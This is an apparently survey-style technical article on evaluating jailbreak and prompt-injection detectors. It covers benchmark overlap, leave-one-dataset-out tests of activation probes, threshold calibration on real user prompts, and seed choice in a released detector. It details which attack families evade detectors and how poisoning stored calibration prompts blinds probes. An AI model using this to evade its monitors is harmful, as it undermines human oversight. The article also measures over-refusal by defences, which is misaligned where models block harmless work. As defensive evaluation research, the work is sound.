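AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used attack datasets, failed. About 15% of the prompts in AdvBench and 10% of those in HarmBench were close paraphrases of prompts in other datasets. AdvBench had few shared 13-grams, so it would have passed a search for copied wording alone. Narendra also left out WildJailbreak as borderline, although its rate of 3.5% is within the limit. Three datasets of harmless prompts failed because their prompts used shared templates.

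The overlap figures depend heavily on the cut-offs. In AART, one of the selected attack collections, no prompts share a 13-gram with the other datasets, but 4.7% share a sequence of seven words. For Dolly, lowering the cosine cut-off from 0.85 to 0.70 raises the overlap from 0.87% to 3.33%. The audit also compares datasets only with each other. A collection with no matches elsewhere could still consist of hundreds of near-copies, which would leak across a random split.

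### Prompts shared by WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak

Overlap between datasets can undermine a test even when the detector never trained on the test dataset. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained a classifier on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three, giving 12 combinations. They found that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share prompts, so some test prompts had also been in the data used to develop the classifier.

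The two combinations involving that pair had by far the highest accuracy. The classifier trained on WildGuardMix was 92.5% accurate on WildJailbreak, and the one trained on WildJailbreak was 90.6% accurate on WildGuardMix. The other ten ranged from 57.3% to 77.6%. Leaving out the two affected combinations lowers the average from 70.3% to 66.1%.

Qiu and Li do not report how many prompts the datasets share, but the overlap needed to explain the high scores can be estimated. A classifier trained on a third dataset, BeaverTails, was 74.3% accurate on WildGuardMix and 68.4% accurate on WildJailbreak. If the classifiers trained on WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix only matched those accuracies on unshared prompts but classified every shared prompt correctly, about 63% of the test prompts in WildGuardMix and 76% of those in WildJailbreak would have to be shared.

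An overlap that large would probably have been measured. The two datasets also resemble each other in ways that make transfer easier. Both consist of single prompts, including artificial jailbreaks that use tactics collected from real users. BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and the fourth dataset contains attacks written in ciphers. Copied prompts probably explain some of the advantage, and similar construction probably explains the rest. Removing the shared prompts and rescoring the classifiers would show how much each contributes.

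## Experiments that hold out whole datasets

Qiu and Li trained on one dataset at a time, but most guard classifiers are trained on many. Randomly splitting the combined data puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), researchers train on all the datasets but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin compared LODO with ordinary cross-validation for probes that detect malicious prompts, and found near-perfect scores under cross-validation but not under LODO.

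### Eighteen datasets and four language models

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. Gandalf, the smallest dataset, has the same system prompt as Mosscap, so Fomin merged the two and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

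The main detector is a linear probe that uses only the activations at the end of the user's message. If the datasets are D₁ to D_K, the score for dataset D_i is

LODO_i = Metric(f trained on every dataset except D_i, tested on D_i)

Fomin pooled the predictions for all the held-out datasets to calculate one AUROC per language model:

| Language model | Five-fold cross-validation | LODO | Reported gap |
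|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, a harmless prompt scores higher than an attack in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation.

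Six of the datasets come with official test sets. On these the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.997, so a conventional test set gave no more warning than cross-validation did. The accuracy of the same probe fell by between 1 and 25 points when Fomin held out the whole dataset:

| Dataset | Official test prompts | Accuracy on them | Prompts when held out | Accuracy on them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
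| jayavibhav | 10,000 | 94.5% | 10,000 | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5% | 10,114 | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 5,000 | 95.8% | 5,000 | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 4,000 | 99.2% | 10,000 | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 116 | 80.2% | 546 | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 2,060 | 97.9% | 8,236 | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron contains only harmless business emails, so every error on it is a false positive, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The deepset gap is smaller than the 3.7-point standard error of its test score, which is based on 116 prompts.

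Accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly across the 17 held-out datasets. Accuracy also depended on the language model. The Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are instructions hidden in tool outputs, and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none.

Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's LODO AUROC. That interval is calculated as if the prompts were independent, and it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of datasets. Mean accuracy over the 17 datasets is 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points between datasets, so the standard error of the mean is about 4 points. Another collection of 17 similar datasets could easily give an average several points higher or lower.

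### How the dataset gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. These 11 datasets supply 61% of the prompts, and the source of each of those prompts determines its label. Fomin argues that the gap arises because a probe can learn to recognise datasets, which works in cross-validation but not on a dataset outside its training data.

Suppose a rule identifies each prompt's dataset perfectly and scores the prompt only by the share of attacks in that dataset. Based on the dataset sizes, its accuracy on Fomin's benchmark would be 90% and its AUROC would be 0.974. That is higher than the real probe's LODO score, although the rule cannot tell an attack from a harmless prompt within any dataset.

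A classifier can also tell which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained one on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. The classifier identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A classifier trained on the raw activations was right for 89.1%. Mosscap must be among the easiest datasets to recognise, because Fomin gave all its prompts the same system prompt, including the password, which is a form of template leakage that affects the whole dataset.

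Being able to identify the datasets does not prove that the probe relies on dataset identity. Business emails and password games differ in content as well as format, so any useful representation would separate them.

### Looking for shortcuts inside the probe

To find out what the probe relies on, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing from training. If w_j is the weight of feature j with all the datasets and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

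r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A retention near 0 means its weight depends on one dataset, and a negative retention means its weight changes sign. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B.

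Of the 14 Llama shortcuts, eight barely distinguish attacks from harmless prompts and mainly indicate which dataset a prompt came from. The other six are much more active on attacks, so a simple comparison of the two classes would make them look useful. One of these six keeps only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset is left out.

These percentages depend on the cut-off. On Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7. Taking the minimum over more datasets also makes low values more likely, much as reporting the best of more seeds makes high scores more likely.

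A feature can also have low retention without being a real shortcut. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts, but it also supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks. A feature that correctly detects these attacks would therefore lose much of its weight without Mosscap, and the measure would count it as a shortcut.

Fomin then removed the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe. If they caused the gap, the LODO score should have risen, but the mean AUROC on the held-out datasets that contain both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap". The result does not rule out shortcuts as a cause either, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and many of those that remained could identify the same datasets.

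### Seven fixes that did not work

Fomin also tried to make the probes generalise better, once on Gemma-3-27B and otherwise on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Change to the probe or its training | Change in overall LODO score |
|---|---|
| Remove the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 points |
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
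| Weight datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Weight datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall score by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify datasets also help detect attacks.

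Fomin takes this as evidence that the two kinds of information partly overlap in the activations. Some overlap is unavoidable in this benchmark because 11 of the 17 datasets contain a single class, so a direction that tells datasets apart will often tell attacks from harmless prompts too. Fomin did not tune the fixes exhaustively. They may have failed because the probe depends on dataset cues that are hard to remove, or because the held-out datasets contain attacks that differ too much from those in the training data.

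### Changing the wording and keeping the intent

Experiments that edit the prompts can separate these explanations better than LODO. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one malicious and one harmless dataset, so a prompt's source always matched its label. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. Probes trained with Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, were then tested on other datasets. Across seven language models and two malicious training sets, they caught 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

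A badly placed threshold could not explain the worst of these results, in which one Gemma-3-27B probe flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes had therefore learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets more than the harm in them. On the original data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, with accuracy above 95% on most pairs of datasets.

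Training on a single pair of datasets is an extreme case. On the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8%. More varied training data seems to help a great deal, although Fomin's training data also included HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests similar to AdvBench.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a language model to resist injected instructions. One shortcut is position, because injected instructions in the training data tend to come late in the prompt. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, Llama-3 trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without that training, it refused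 them 0.5% and 4% of the time.

They also tested five separate filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Lakera Guard rejected 58.5% of these prompts but only 9.1% of ordinary harmless ones. The difference of 49.4 points is the basis for their headline claim that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but it compares two different sets of prompts. They also deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts, which is a better test:

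| Filter | Rejected with trigger words | Rejected without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% | 30.1 points |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% | 10.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% | 9.8 |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% | 0.9 |

The words therefore explain about a fifth of Lakera Guard's increase and most of ProtectAI's, and something else about the 113 prompts must explain the rest.

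Li and colleagues report a third shortcut, poor performance on topics missing from the defence's training data, but the evidence for it is weaker. StruQ lowered Llama-3's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 31.6% to 12.8%. The researchers did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the training may have damaged the model's reasoning on every topic.

These experiments show that detectors and defences can learn surface cues, but they do not measure how many points those cues add to a published score. The cue can also be the form of the whole input. Liu tested the detector PIGuard on 62 attack texts placed inside tool outputs. PIGuard had trained on 53 of them as short prompts, and it caught 52.1% of those 53, compared with 55.8% of the nine it had never seen.

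### How much of the gap is leakage?

The gap between cross-validation and LODO scores reflects both leakage and real distribution shift, because a new dataset can bring new kinds of attack as well as new formatting. The gap therefore overstates the inflation. As with known jailbreak templates, the amount of inflation depends on what the paper claims, because 0.996 is a fair estimate of performance on new prompts from the same 18 sources.

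The gap also appears in the four datasets with official test sets that contain both classes, where it averages 15 points when weighted by size. Recognizing the dataset helps a probe much less there, since half the prompts in jayavibhav, for example, are attacks and half are harmless. The gap may arise because the probe learns cues that separate the classes only within one dataset, which is another form of leakage, or because the held-out attacks are of an unfamiliar kind.

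A lack of training data cannot explain the gap, because LODO trains on more data than five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation withholds 20% of the prompts each time, while LODO withholds at most 14%, when the held-out dataset is BIPIA. When HarmBench is held out, LODO withholds only 0.4% of the prompts, yet the probe misses more than half of the attacks. The extra training data slightly helps LODO and so makes the gap smaller. Losing every example of one kind of attack does matter, but because it causes distribution shift, not because it shrinks the training set.

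The gap also shrinks when related datasets stay in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on either one had helped the probe classify the other. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. LODO leaves these copies in the training data, so its scores for harmless prompts are probably somewhat too high.

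#### Thresholds and pooled scores

The accuracy gaps depend on the threshold, which Fomin kept at 0.5. Accuracy can fall because the probe ranks the new prompts badly or because their scores have all moved up or down. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than 1 point on jayavibhav, so a misplaced threshold explains very little of jayavibhav's accuracy gap, the largest in the table.

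Attacks make up 95% of BIPIA, so flagging everything would earn an F1 of 0.976, and a threshold of 0.01 may come close to doing that. The AUROC on BIPIA under LODO is only 0.655, so the 17 points on that dataset are not evidence of a good detector with a bad threshold.

Pooling brings back some of the threshold problems that AUROC normally avoids. A pooled LODO score compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If one probe tends to give higher scores, some pairs are ranked in the wrong order even when both probes rank their own test prompts well. The five probes in cross-validation train on nearly the same mixture, so pooling hardly affects their AUROC. Pooling therefore widens the gap between the cross-validation and LODO scores. In simulations with no signal, *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* found that pooled AUROC fell below 0.5,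 while AUROC averaged over the folds stayed at 0.5.

One cause, which Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) explain in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, is that holding out examples of one class lowers that class's share of the training data and so pushes predictions towards the other class. In Fomin's benchmark, attacks make up 41% of the training prompts when Mosscap is held out and 52% when Dolly is. The effect is probably small here because Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, and because Austin and colleagues found little bias where classifiers performed well.

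Averaging the AUROCs of individual datasets would avoid the problem, but AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class. For the six datasets with both classes, the individual LODO AUROCs range from 0.655 to 0.994. Pooling cannot affect these scores, so the probe does rank prompts poorly on some new datasets.

#### Different prompts and chosen layers

The two accuracy columns in the table of six datasets also use different prompts. Mosscap's official test set has 27,728 prompts, while its LODO score uses 10,114 from the benchmark. Easier prompts in the official test set would inflate the accuracy gap, and harder ones would shrink it. The AUROC gaps avoid this problem because cross-validation and LODO both use the benchmark prompts.

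Fomin also compares cross-validation with LODO on the datasets that contain both classes. Without BIPIA, the average accuracy gap is 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. With BIPIA, the reported average rises to 41.1 points. That is impossible for the main probe, which classifies 63.1% of BIPIA correctly, so its gap there is at most 36.9 points. Either these figures describe another probe or one of them is wrong, so the 12.5-point average may also be unreliable.

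Choosing layers by their LODO scores has the opposite effect. Fomin did this for Gemma and the two Qwen models, which makes their LODO scores slightly too high and their gaps too small. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin used the final layer by default, although layer 27 had a slightly higher LODO accuracy.

With so few datasets, a single one can determine which layer looks best. Moving from layer 19 to layer 31 on Llama raised overall LODO accuracy by 10.2 points, and about 8 of those came from BIPIA, where accuracy rose from 7.4% to 63.1%. A layer chosen this way might not be the best one for a dataset outside these 17.

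### Holding out only the attacks

Some detectors do very well on attack sources absent from their training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard by withholding each of four attack families from training in turn. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average, with no false positives.

The harmless prompts used for training and testing in that experiment came from the same pool, so a detector could succeed by learning what that pool looks like and flagging everything else. All four families also try to extract a system prompt, so the prompts in a withheld family still have the same aim as those seen in training. AdvGuard may generalise this well, but confirming it would require testing on harmless prompts from a new source.

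A low score on a held-out dataset can also mislead, because only the difference between that score and the dataset's score in ordinary cross-validation is evidence of leakage or shift. Goehausen and Sousa, who run LODO as a routine check on their detector, found that the detector scored far below its average on ilion-bench, a benchmark built on role play. But ilion-bench was also difficult in ordinary cross-validation, where the detector's F1 was 74.6%, compared with 97.4% for all the benchmarks together.

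### Detecting that an attack source is new

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, studied whether a system can notice that attacks have started to come from an unfamiliar source. They used eleven attack methods and four language models, and held out one method at a time in 330 configurations. Their detector, Persist-3, works in four steps:

1. For each known method k, measure how far a new prompt's activations are from the typical activations for that method.
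2. Convert the distance to p_k = (1 + c) / (n + 1), where c is the number of the method's n calibration prompts that are at least as far away. A small p_k means that the prompt would be unusual for that method.
3. Average −log p_k over the last ten prompts for each method, and keep the smallest average, which belongs to the method that fits best.
4. Raise an alarm if this number stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

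This is a form of conformal prediction, which judges a new example by its rank among calibration examples. Qian and colleagues set the threshold using only known methods, so the held-out method could not influence it. Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of test streams, and a second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method.

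Their confidence intervals are wide, at 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for the other detector. Qian and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the held-out sources instead of individual prompts, so, unlike Fomin's narrow interval, they reflect how much the result depends on which attack methods happened to be in the study.

Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how different a method was from the nearest known method. Part of that correlation is built in, because Qian and colleagues measured the difference with the same −log p values that trigger the alarm. The pattern still fits Fomin's result for AdvBench and HarmBench.

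Adding either detector to an existing guard blocked more attacks. In a replay of attacks that had originally succeeded, MTK alone blocked 39.7%, and adding the detectors separately raised this to 47.1% and 49.7%, respectively. For Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the share rose from 30.4% to 37.4% and 40.0%. These figures assume that every prompt after an alarm goes to a stricter check that stops the harmful response. The streams contained only attacks, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary users' prompts would set off an alarm.

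## Re-running released detectors on new prompts and real user traffic

Researchers who hold out a dataset usually train the detector themselves. Re-running another team's released detector tests the configuration behind a published score, including its seed and the example prompts it depends on. Tehabsim and colleagues re-ran MTK and found that the published AUROCs held up, but that it caught far fewer attacks when they set its threshold using real users' prompts.

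### Four detectors on four language models

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK and reported a mean AUROC of 0.940 over ten jailbreak attacks and four language models. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the September 2026 release on the same four models and found an average AUROC of 0.938. The release has twelve attack families because it counts three versions of one attack separately.

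They also tested three other detectors that use a language model's internals. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (how the model's weights would change in response to it) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. The third is a linear probe trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts. As a simple baseline, they added windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is. Some detectors needed adapting to other language models, so Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking.

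Each detector had two thresholds, both meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The curated threshold came from 200 Dolly prompts and the real-user threshold from about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues then measured false alarms on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and 500 prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

### What a corrected threshold costs

With the curated threshold, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. Other detectors also had high false-positive rates on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5%. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed these rates little, so hidden attacks among the "harmless" prompts are unlikely to be the main cause.

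The false-positive rates of MTK and the linear probe rose partly because their reference and calibration data both include prompts from Dolly, which supplies 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues excluded those exact prompts from calibration, but the remaining Dolly prompts resemble them and get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. This overlap cannot explain the whole increase, because false-positive rates also rose for GradSafe and windowed perplexity, which do not use Dolly as reference data.

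Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the higher threshold also let more attacks through. On Llama-2, average detection over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The results for Llama-3 were:

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, curated threshold | Detection, curated threshold | Detection, real-user threshold, 5% budget | Detection, real-user threshold, 1% budget | Mean AUROC |
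|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.962 |
| GradSafe | 11.0% | 85.6% | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.947 |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.938 |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% | 16.0% | 0.595 |
| HiddenDetect | 6.8% | 13.1% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.591 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the linear probe's 41.6% is the highest average detection rate that any of the four internal detectors reached on any language model. MTK has the highest mean AUROC but caught less than half as many attacks as the probe. If attack and harmless scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.962 would imply a detection rate of about 81% at a 5% false-positive rate and 57% at 1%. MTK came fairly close to the 81% but fell far short of the 57%.

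The results at a target false-positive rate of 1% are noisy because only about ten calibration prompts determine the threshold. MTK's best average detection rate was 36.9%, on Vicuna, but the threshold flagged 2.0% of the harmless test prompts, twice the intended rate. On the other three models, MTK's average detection rate was between 12.5% and 17.4%.

Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of attacks on Llama-2 at a 5% false-positive rate, using Dolly for the harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 42 prompts from a similar attack. It caught 39 (92.9%) with the Dolly threshold and 18 with the real-user threshold. The published figure is therefore roughly reproducible, but only with a threshold that flags 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used ToxicChat in their main evaluation, with a threshold set on 20% of the validation data. The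 released code does not include that step, so Tehabsim and colleagues could only approximate it.

A threshold can also fail when the prompts stay the same and the language model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the language model. The thresholds initially flagged 1% of harmless prompts. After the update, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

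Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the false-positive rate without new labels, but it also makes those prompts a target for tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones chosen for their high scores, the recalibrated probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Large differences between attack families

Average detection rates hide large differences between attack families. These are some of MTK's results with the real-user threshold and a 5% budget:

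| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| IJP | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |

Every result in the table has an AUROC of at least 0.85. Other detectors had similar gaps between AUROC and detection rate. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%.

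The SAA figures don't seem to depend on the one harmful request that all 500 prompts share. When Tehabsim and colleagues used 850 different requests, detection rates were almost the same as before, at 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3, 99.9% on Mistral and 1.8% on Vicuna.

A missed attack prompt does not always lead to harm, because the language model may refuse or give a useless answer. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that an automatic grader had called harmful, and judged that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. Their detection rates therefore measure the share of attack prompts a detector recognises, which is also what the original papers report.

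### Seeds that rank near the top

MTK's seed determines its reference prompts, the attack prompts used to test it, and the random choices in its scoring algorithm. Tehabsim and colleagues ran seeds 0 to 49 on each language model, and added the release's seed where it fell outside that range. The release uses seed 27 for Llama-2, 143 for Llama-3, 47 for Mistral and 56 for Vicuna. Seed 27 ranked second by mean AUROC on Llama-2, and the other three ranked first on their models.

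Suppose someone had picked each seed arbitrarily, without seeing any results. If every rank was equally likely and the four choices were independent, the chance of three first places and one second place, or of four first places, would be

5 / (50 × 51 × 50 × 51)

or about 1 in 1.3 million. Tehabsim and colleagues say, "We do not infer why these seeds were selected". The calculation makes an arbitrary choice very unlikely, but it cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations:

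- Someone compared seeds by their test scores, which inflates the result.
- Someone compared them on separate data. This is legitimate, because the reference prompts are part of the detector and some sets may really be better.
- The developers kept one seed for each model and adjusted other settings until the results were good, so that the settings came to suit that seed's data.

The seeds probably made little difference to the mean AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues plot the AUROC for each seed without printing the values, and describe the variation as relatively small. In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations for MTK of at most 0.006, and mostly 0.000, over three runs. When they changed the datasets that supply the reference prompts, the standard deviation was 0.034 and the mean AUROC fell to 0.880. Changing the datasets is a bigger change than using a new seed,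 but the result shows that the error bars from the three runs leave out much of the uncertainty about the reference data.

Detection rates depend much more on the seed. MTK caught every SAA prompt on Mistral with the release's seed, but across the 50 seeds its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The range was the same when Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts.

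Their baseline runs for a later experiment averaged the results of three sets of reference prompts. Comparing those averages with the release's seed gives a rough idea of how much the seed raises detection over all twelve families, at a 5% budget:

| Language model | Release's seed | Average of three reference sets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57.0% | 56.3% | 0.7 points |
| Llama-3 | 74.2% | 72.0% | 2.2 |
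| Mistral | 60.8% | 46.9% | 13.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.4% | 51.7% | 3.7 |

Three sets are too few for a precise estimate, and Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the variation between reference sets is not consistently larger than the noise from sampling prompts. Still, the seed used in the release did better on all four models.

### Adding examples of one attack

To see why the reference prompts matter so much, it helps to look at how MTK computes a score. At each layer, it finds the k harmless reference prompts nearest to the new prompt. For the j-th nearest, it counts the malicious reference prompts that are even closer, m_j, and calculates

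r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × (m_1 + m_2 + ... + m_k)

With the default k of 10, r is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and 9.5 if four malicious prompts are closer than all ten harmless ones. MTK then uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how unusual a data point is, to compare the values of r across layers with those of harmless prompts.

On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references nearby than harmless prompts did, so MTK detects an unusual pattern in prompts rather than harm.

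Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of them from the SAA test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold each time. Each figure is an average over three reference sets:

| Language model | SAA detection, original references | SAA detection, control | SAA detection, SAA examples added | Other families, original references | Other families, SAA examples added |
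|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the added examples raised SAA detection from almost zero to 100%, although no test prompt was among them. Template leakage could have the same effect. If MTK's developers had happened to include such examples, the paper could have reported perfect detection of SAA, and readers might have concluded that MTK could detect attacks it had never seen. A search for exact duplicates between the reference and test prompts would have found none.

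An operator who already knows about an attack has good reason to add examples of it, but doing so can reduce detection of other attacks. On Llama-3, average detection over all twelve families rose only from 72.0% to 75.0%, because detection of the other eleven got worse. On Mistral, the average fell from 46.9% to 11.4%.

MTK's original reference prompts contain no jailbreaks, so this kind of leakage does not explain its published scores. However, Zhang and colleagues built their test attacks from AdvBench, which also supplies 100 of the malicious references in the release. Unless they removed duplicates, some harmful requests may appear in both sets.

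A few badly formatted reference prompts can change a detector's score. Tehabsim and colleagues found three formatting errors among the 1,600 reference prompts that the release uses for Llama-2. Over 50 seeds, the number of these errors in the reference set had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the AUROC for SAA. Replacing the faulty prompts with ordinary malicious ones lowered that AUROC, while replacing ordinary prompts made much less difference. The seed therefore affected the score partly by determining how many faulty prompts the detector used.

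### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, and gives accuracy on both sets for nine of them. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those to 33.8% on the new ones.

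These accuracies mix two abilities, because the public set contains about 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten. A guard that allows nearly everything gets credit for the harmless prompts in the public set and has few to get right in the new one. Assuming that each guard is equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets, Young's figures imply the detection rates in the last two columns:

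| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
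| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points but its detection rate fell by only about 3, so the different mix of prompts explains most of its drop. The mix does not explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, whose detection rate fell by about 61 points.

Young concludes that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises best because its accuracy fell least. But its accuracy had little room to fall, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and classified only 65.7% of the harmless ones correctly. It also often failed to give a usable verdict. It classified 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and wrongly allowed 12.5%, and its answers to the remaining 37.6% fitted neither category.

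#### Memorisation or harder prompts?

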